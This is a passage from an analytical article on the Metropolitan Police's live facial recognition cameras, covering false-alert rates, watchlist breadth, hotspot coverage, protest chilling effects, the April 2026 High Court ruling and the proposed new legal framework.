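Carlo and Thompson told the High Court that their concerns, including that false matches lead to intrusive questioning, had grown as the Met used the cameras more. If the error rate stays the same, doubling the number of scans will about double the number of false alerts. Green politicians at London's City Hall once counted almost 771,000 faces scanned over five years, according to Biometric Update. At its 2026 pace, the Met scans that many in less than two months.

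So far, the higher threshold has more than offset this growth. At the early-2024 rate, the 4.6 million faces scanned by mid-October 2026 would have produced nearly 140 false alerts instead of 17. But the improvement may have ended. Over almost the same months of 2025, there were 12 false alerts. The difference could be chance, but with the threshold still at 0.64, more people walking past should produce more false alerts. The watchlists also grew during 2026, from about 16,800 people to 18,600.

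The Met next planned to have fixed cameras in place in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Critics accused it of "rushing ahead" without regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026). Cameras on Oxford Street were due to start scanning shoppers in December, Crow's Nest reported in *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

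In four sessions at Oxford Circus between February and September 2026, the Met's cameras scanned about 152,000 faces and led to 14 arrests, with no false alerts. That is about one arrest for every 11,000 faces, compared with one for every 2,700 in the Croydon pilot. Fixed cameras in the West End may therefore have to scan about four times as many people for each arrest as the Croydon pilot did.

The number of mistakes the cameras add will depend on how often the police use them. Each session at Oxford Circus scanned about 38,000 faces. If the Met ran one set of cameras there about once a week, as it did in Croydon, the 2026 error rate would mean about seven false alerts a year. Running them every day would mean about 50, roughly three times as many as all of London had in the first nine and a half months of 2026.

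## Are the watchlists and locations too broad, and do the cameras deter people?

Carlo would still object to the cameras even if they never misidentified anyone, because of whom the police look for, where they look and how that affects protest. The Met's rules on watchlists and locations are broad, but the High Court found them clear enough to uphold. There is good evidence that the cameras have changed Carlo's own behaviour, but much less that they have changed anyone else's.

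### Who goes on a watchlist

The policy that the Met replaced in September 2024 let officers list "victims", people at "risk of harm" and "associates" of others on the list, according to Big Brother Watch. The new policy has no category for associates but still lets officers list some victims and people at risk, although Big Brother Watch says it removed these broad categories. Holgate and Farbey quote a clause that covers victims of serious crime and vulnerable people who need help to stay safe, if specific intelligence suggests they are likely to be near the cameras. Listing a victim must also be necessary for an investigation or for the victim's own safety.

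Most people on the lists are there for other reasons. For a crime hotspot, the policy allows five groups:

- people the local command unit is seeking on suspicion of a type of offence that is a problem in that hotspot
- people the Met suspects of serious crime
- people wanted by the courts
- people under court orders linked to those types of offence, if a breach could lead to arrest
- offenders whom police, probation and prisons manage jointly to protect the public

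Officers choose the relevant types of offence from a list of eleven, which includes terrorism and firearms but also theft, criminal damage and immigration offences. People wanted by the courts can be listed however minor their offence. The watchlists therefore go well beyond the "most serious cases" for which Carlo would reserve the cameras. The police can reply that a warrant is a more objective reason for listing someone than an officer's interest in them, because a judge or magistrate decided to issue it.

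The equality commission's statistician found that the watchlists in 130 deployments ranged from 13,419 to 19,199 names. On average, the cameras positively identified 0.06% of the people on the list, or about nine people on a list of average length. The share ranged from zero to 0.16%.

Such a low rate suggests that officers choose most of the names without much regard to the place. The lengths of the lists also suggest this. If local crime problems largely determined who was listed, some lists would probably be much shorter than others, but none had fewer than 13,000 names. The low rate does not mean that the other 15,500 people should not have been listed, since nobody would expect them all to walk down one street in an afternoon.

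Squires, the claimants' barrister, also noticed that some lists from different locations were exactly the same length, and argued that the Met had reused them. The judges agreed that coincidence could not easily explain the matching lengths. They did not decide whether the Met had reused lists because the claimants had not made this part of their formal case.

The judges reasoned that if police can use a list to locate some people, adding others to it causes "no more or less intrusion" on the innocent. That is true of the scan itself, but a longer list also produces extra false alerts, although these are few at the Met's current threshold.

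A long list can also make a deployment easier to justify. An officer looking for three local burglars might struggle to defend scanning 13,000 people, but with 15,000 names on the list, a few arrests are likely in almost any busy place.

### How much of London the hotspot rule covers

The policy defines a crime hotspot as an area 300 to 500 metres across where, compared with the rest of its command unit, the crime rate is in the top quarter or crime is rising fast. Command units are the large districts into which the Met divides London. Officers can use crime data, intelligence or "operational experience" to decide whether an area qualifies, and can also place cameras on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot.

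The Met scores each hexagon on its map by the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they happened. It then adjusts the score for crime in neighbouring hexagons, so that an incident just over the boundary still counts.

The rule covers a large area because each command unit has its own top quarter, so part of a quiet suburb can qualify even if it has little crime by London standards. An area can also qualify on either its crime rate or the rise in that rate. If no area were in the top quarter for both, half of London would be a hotspot.

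Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, estimated the coverage for the claimants, and Chiswick replied with the Met's estimates.

| Estimate | Source | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | Utley, second report | Share of London's whole area that is in a hotspot (47%) or in the 300-metre zone around one (38%) |
| 62% | Utley, third report | Share of London's roads and paths that is in a hotspot (52%) or on an access route (10%) |
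| 25% | Met | Share of London's whole area that is in a hotspot |
| 7.6% | Met | Share of London's whole area that is in a hotspot and where cameras could physically go |

Chiswick objected that the 85% included back gardens, private buildings and the Thames, where the police could not put a camera. Utley had also counted everywhere within 300 metres of a hotspot as an access route. He answered most of this criticism by counting only roads and paths, which lowered his figure to 62%.

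The 62% and the 7.6% can't be compared directly because they are shares of different things. The Met's figures imply that cameras could go on about 30% of the land in hotspots (7.6 divided by 25). If the same is true of the rest of London, the 7.6% amounts to about a quarter of all the places where cameras could go. It is therefore fairer to compare the Met's 25% with Utley's 52%, both of which exclude access routes.

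Much of the remaining gap may come from areas that qualify only because crime is rising. The policy allows these areas, but Chiswick's description of the scoring does not mention them. Utley's figure may therefore be closer to what the policy permits, while the Met's may be closer to what the force currently does.

Big Brother Watch says the cameras can go in "the vast majority of the city". That fits Utley's first estimate better than his second, though the second is also a majority. The Met's 7.6% is no better a guide to what a Londoner might encounter, because people walk on streets, not through private gardens. The Met also may not use every street where it is allowed to put cameras.

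Neither side measured how many people pass through the hotspots, which matters more to Carlo's complaint than the hotspots' area. Her lawyers argued that the Met could choose "virtually any high footfall area in London". Chiswick accepted that crime and crowds often go together, but said that the Tate Modern, Tower Bridge and Knightsbridge were busy but did not qualify as crime hotspots. The Met had also used cameras in quieter hotspots such as Thornton Heath, where about nine faces a minute passed them, compared with 97 at the Westfield shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush. Chiswick's examples show that "virtually any" is too strong, but not what share of London's busy places the rule excludes.

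### Are the cameras concentrated in ethnic minority areas?

Thompson told the court that the Met often puts the cameras in places with larger Black communities. Squires argued that the policy's loose rules on location could lead to more deployments in ethnic minority areas. William Page, the law lecturer who criticised the lack of an equality claim, writes on the legal blog Inforrm that wider reporting supports this concern. But he gives no figures, and the judges do not mention any from either side.

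Every command unit has hotspots, so the hotspot rule alone does not send cameras to the parts of London with the most Black residents. But a group of senior officers decides which bids for the cameras to accept, and the judges describe no rule requiring it to spread deployments evenly. Crime data can also reflect past policing, because officers find more drugs and knives where they search more people. The Met could follow its data and still send cameras mainly to neighbourhoods it already polices heavily.

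The most useful evidence would be a comparison of the hotspots the Met chose with those it didn't, including the ethnicity of the people who use them.

Under the policy, authorising officers should consider whether a deployment would particularly affect one group, and anyone applying to use the cameras must provide an equality assessment. Page doubts that this would prevent police from choosing locations in a racially discriminatory way. His doubt is reasonable, because an officer can consider the effect on a group and still approve the deployment.

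### Protests, the Carnival and covered faces

Lawyers use the term "chilling effect" for people giving up lawful activity because they expect to be watched. Carlo offered herself as an example. She was active in a republican group that organised a demonstration at the King's Coronation in 2023 but stayed away after the Met announced it would use facial recognition there. She also avoids the Notting Hill Carnival because of the cameras.

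This is first-hand evidence of changed behaviour, and the Met did not dispute that Carlo could bring a human rights claim as someone affected. But she has campaigned against the cameras for years, so she is probably much more likely than most people to stay away because of them.

Carlo said she had also seen police stop people for covering their faces near the cameras. At London Bridge in February 2024, she asked an officer why he had tried to stop one of them. She said he accepted that people were entitled to cover their faces but called it "suspicious activity" that justified questioning them. Her account doesn't show how common such stops are, but if they are common, people who cover their faces to avoid a scan may be stopped by police instead. Chiswick had dismissed Carlo's concern that protesters could face identity checks for wearing masks.

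The Met warns in its own policy that using the cameras at a protest "may deter individuals" from exercising their rights to free association and expression, and that using them outside a place of worship may keep people from attending. Officers must weigh these risks before a deployment and consider whether they could achieve the same aim less intrusively. But the policy does not rule out using the cameras at protests, and a march may pass through a crime hotspot where they are already running.

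The policy also counts reassuring people that they can exercise their rights safely as a point in a deployment's favour. The police could apply this argument to the Carnival, where they stopped 86 registered sex offenders in 2026 and arrested seven, according to the Home Office. Some people might feel safer attending, while others might stay away as Carlo does, and the arrest figures don't indicate which group is larger.

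The Equality and Human Rights Commission takes a position between Carlo's and the Met's. Angharad Davies, who leads its work on police facial recognition, told the court that using the technology responsibly can help prevent crime, but that using it at protests risks a chilling effect and requires "a higher justification".

Davies's evidence and the Met's policy suggest the risk is real, but neither measures how many people the cameras deter. Carlo's evidence about her supporters doesn't measure this either. She said tens of thousands of them object to the spread of live facial recognition, and she worried that some would be less willing to demonstrate. But many of those who object may protest anyway.

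Opinion surveys have a similar weakness, because someone may approve of the cameras in general and still avoid a march where police are using them. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) draws on research with a nationally representative sample of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, which covered their awareness of the technology, how acceptable they found different uses and what concerned them.

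A better test would be to compare attendance at similar events with and without cameras, or to ask people why they skipped an event they had planned to attend. Researchers could plan such a study because the Met normally announces deployments in advance. The announcements also complicate the Met's case for openness, because although they give people a chance to avoid the cameras, someone who wants to attend a particular protest may have to miss it to do so, as Carlo did at the Coronation.

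### What the High Court decided

The judgment of 21 April 2026 settled only whether the Met's policy was "in accordance with the law". The rights to free expression and assembly have an equivalent test, and both sides agreed that the answer would be the same for those rights. A broad power can pass the test if clear principles govern its use.

Squires argued that "operational experience" was too vague a basis for choosing a hotspot. He also said that nothing stopped the Met from looking in north-east London for someone who lived and committed crimes in the south-west. The Met's barrister, Anya Proops, accepted that three of the five groups on a hotspot list need no link to the location: suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts and offenders under joint management.

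But the judges held that the rules on purpose, watchlists and locations worked together, and that officers also had to refuse any disproportionate deployment. They took "operational experience" to mean the knowledge the force had built up, not one officer's hunch. They also thought it significant that Squires, unlike in the Bridges case, did not identify any specific missing safeguards, which made it harder to show that the rules were too vague.

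On protest, the judges relied on the policy's instructions to consider the chilling effect. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) calls this assessment, together with the power to refuse or change a deployment, "a real and effective safeguard". That finding concerns the written policy, and the judges did not examine how often officers had refused a deployment because of it.

The judges excluded much of the evidence that might have informed a wider debate. They refused to admit most of Carlo's first statement, her third, which was mainly opinion, and her fifth, which included her account of people covering their faces. That account concerned how officers applied the policy, and the claimants had challenged only its wording. The judges did not find the account false. They refused Utley's reports because the share of a city that a policy covers does not determine whether it is lawful. They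 compared Chiswick's exchanges with Utley to a game of ping pong, and refused her third statement too.

The judges said that Squires had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk of racial discrimination. Page argues that the claimants' narrow approach left large questions unanswered. The court did not consider whether the police needed to include every type of offence on their list, or whether any particular deployment was proportionate. It also declined to speculate about future uses of the technology, although the Met was already testing fixed cameras in Croydon. In Page's view, the policy's legality still rests on "an incomplete legal analysis".

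This criticism of the case is fair, but it applies less to the judges, who could rule only on the arguments before them. The claimants also had reason to leave out proportionality, because the Court of Appeal had rejected that argument in the Bridges case and the High Court would normally have to follow that decision.

They could still have used the Met's own policy, under which a deployment is less likely to be proportionate the more people's rights it affects. The appeal judges in the Bridges case, by contrast, had given the number of people no extra weight. An argument based on that difference would have been closer to Carlo's complaint about scanning millions of people.

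### The appeal and the promised law

On the day of the judgment, Thompson said he had decided to appeal. Big Brother Watch said it supported him and began raising money for the case. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that Carlo also intended to appeal. It is not clear whether the Court of Appeal has since agreed to hear the case.

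Carlo said the appeal would seek to limit the cameras to the most serious cases. That would be difficult, because appeal courts are usually reluctant to hear arguments that a party chose not to make earlier.

Parliament could directly impose the limit she wants. The Home Office consulted on a new law between December 2025 and February 2026 and announced its plans on 4 November. It intends to require independent testing for bias and to write a statutory code of practice. A new watchdog would check that forces comply and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop them using the technology.

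Big Brother Watch welcomed the consultation in *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) and called it urgent because the government planned to expand police use of the cameras. In April, the group said the promise of a legal framework was encouraging but found it "alarming" that ministers were also committing to a five-fold increase in the technology. Carlo's own reaction to the November plan is less clear.

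The plan leaves much of Carlo's dispute with the police open. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code. The second question matters because ministers can usually change a code more easily than an Act.

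When Webster published his statement on 17 November, the government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules. A week later, the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced that MPs would examine whether live facial recognition and other police technologies were delivering the intended benefits.

The government has said little about how serious an offence must be before police can use the cameras to find a suspect. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, said she would not expect police to use them over an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *Civil liberty groups say the UK police's live facial recognition tech is 'intrusive' and 'indiscriminate'*. A law that excluded only such minor cases would probably leave the Met's watchlists almost unchanged.
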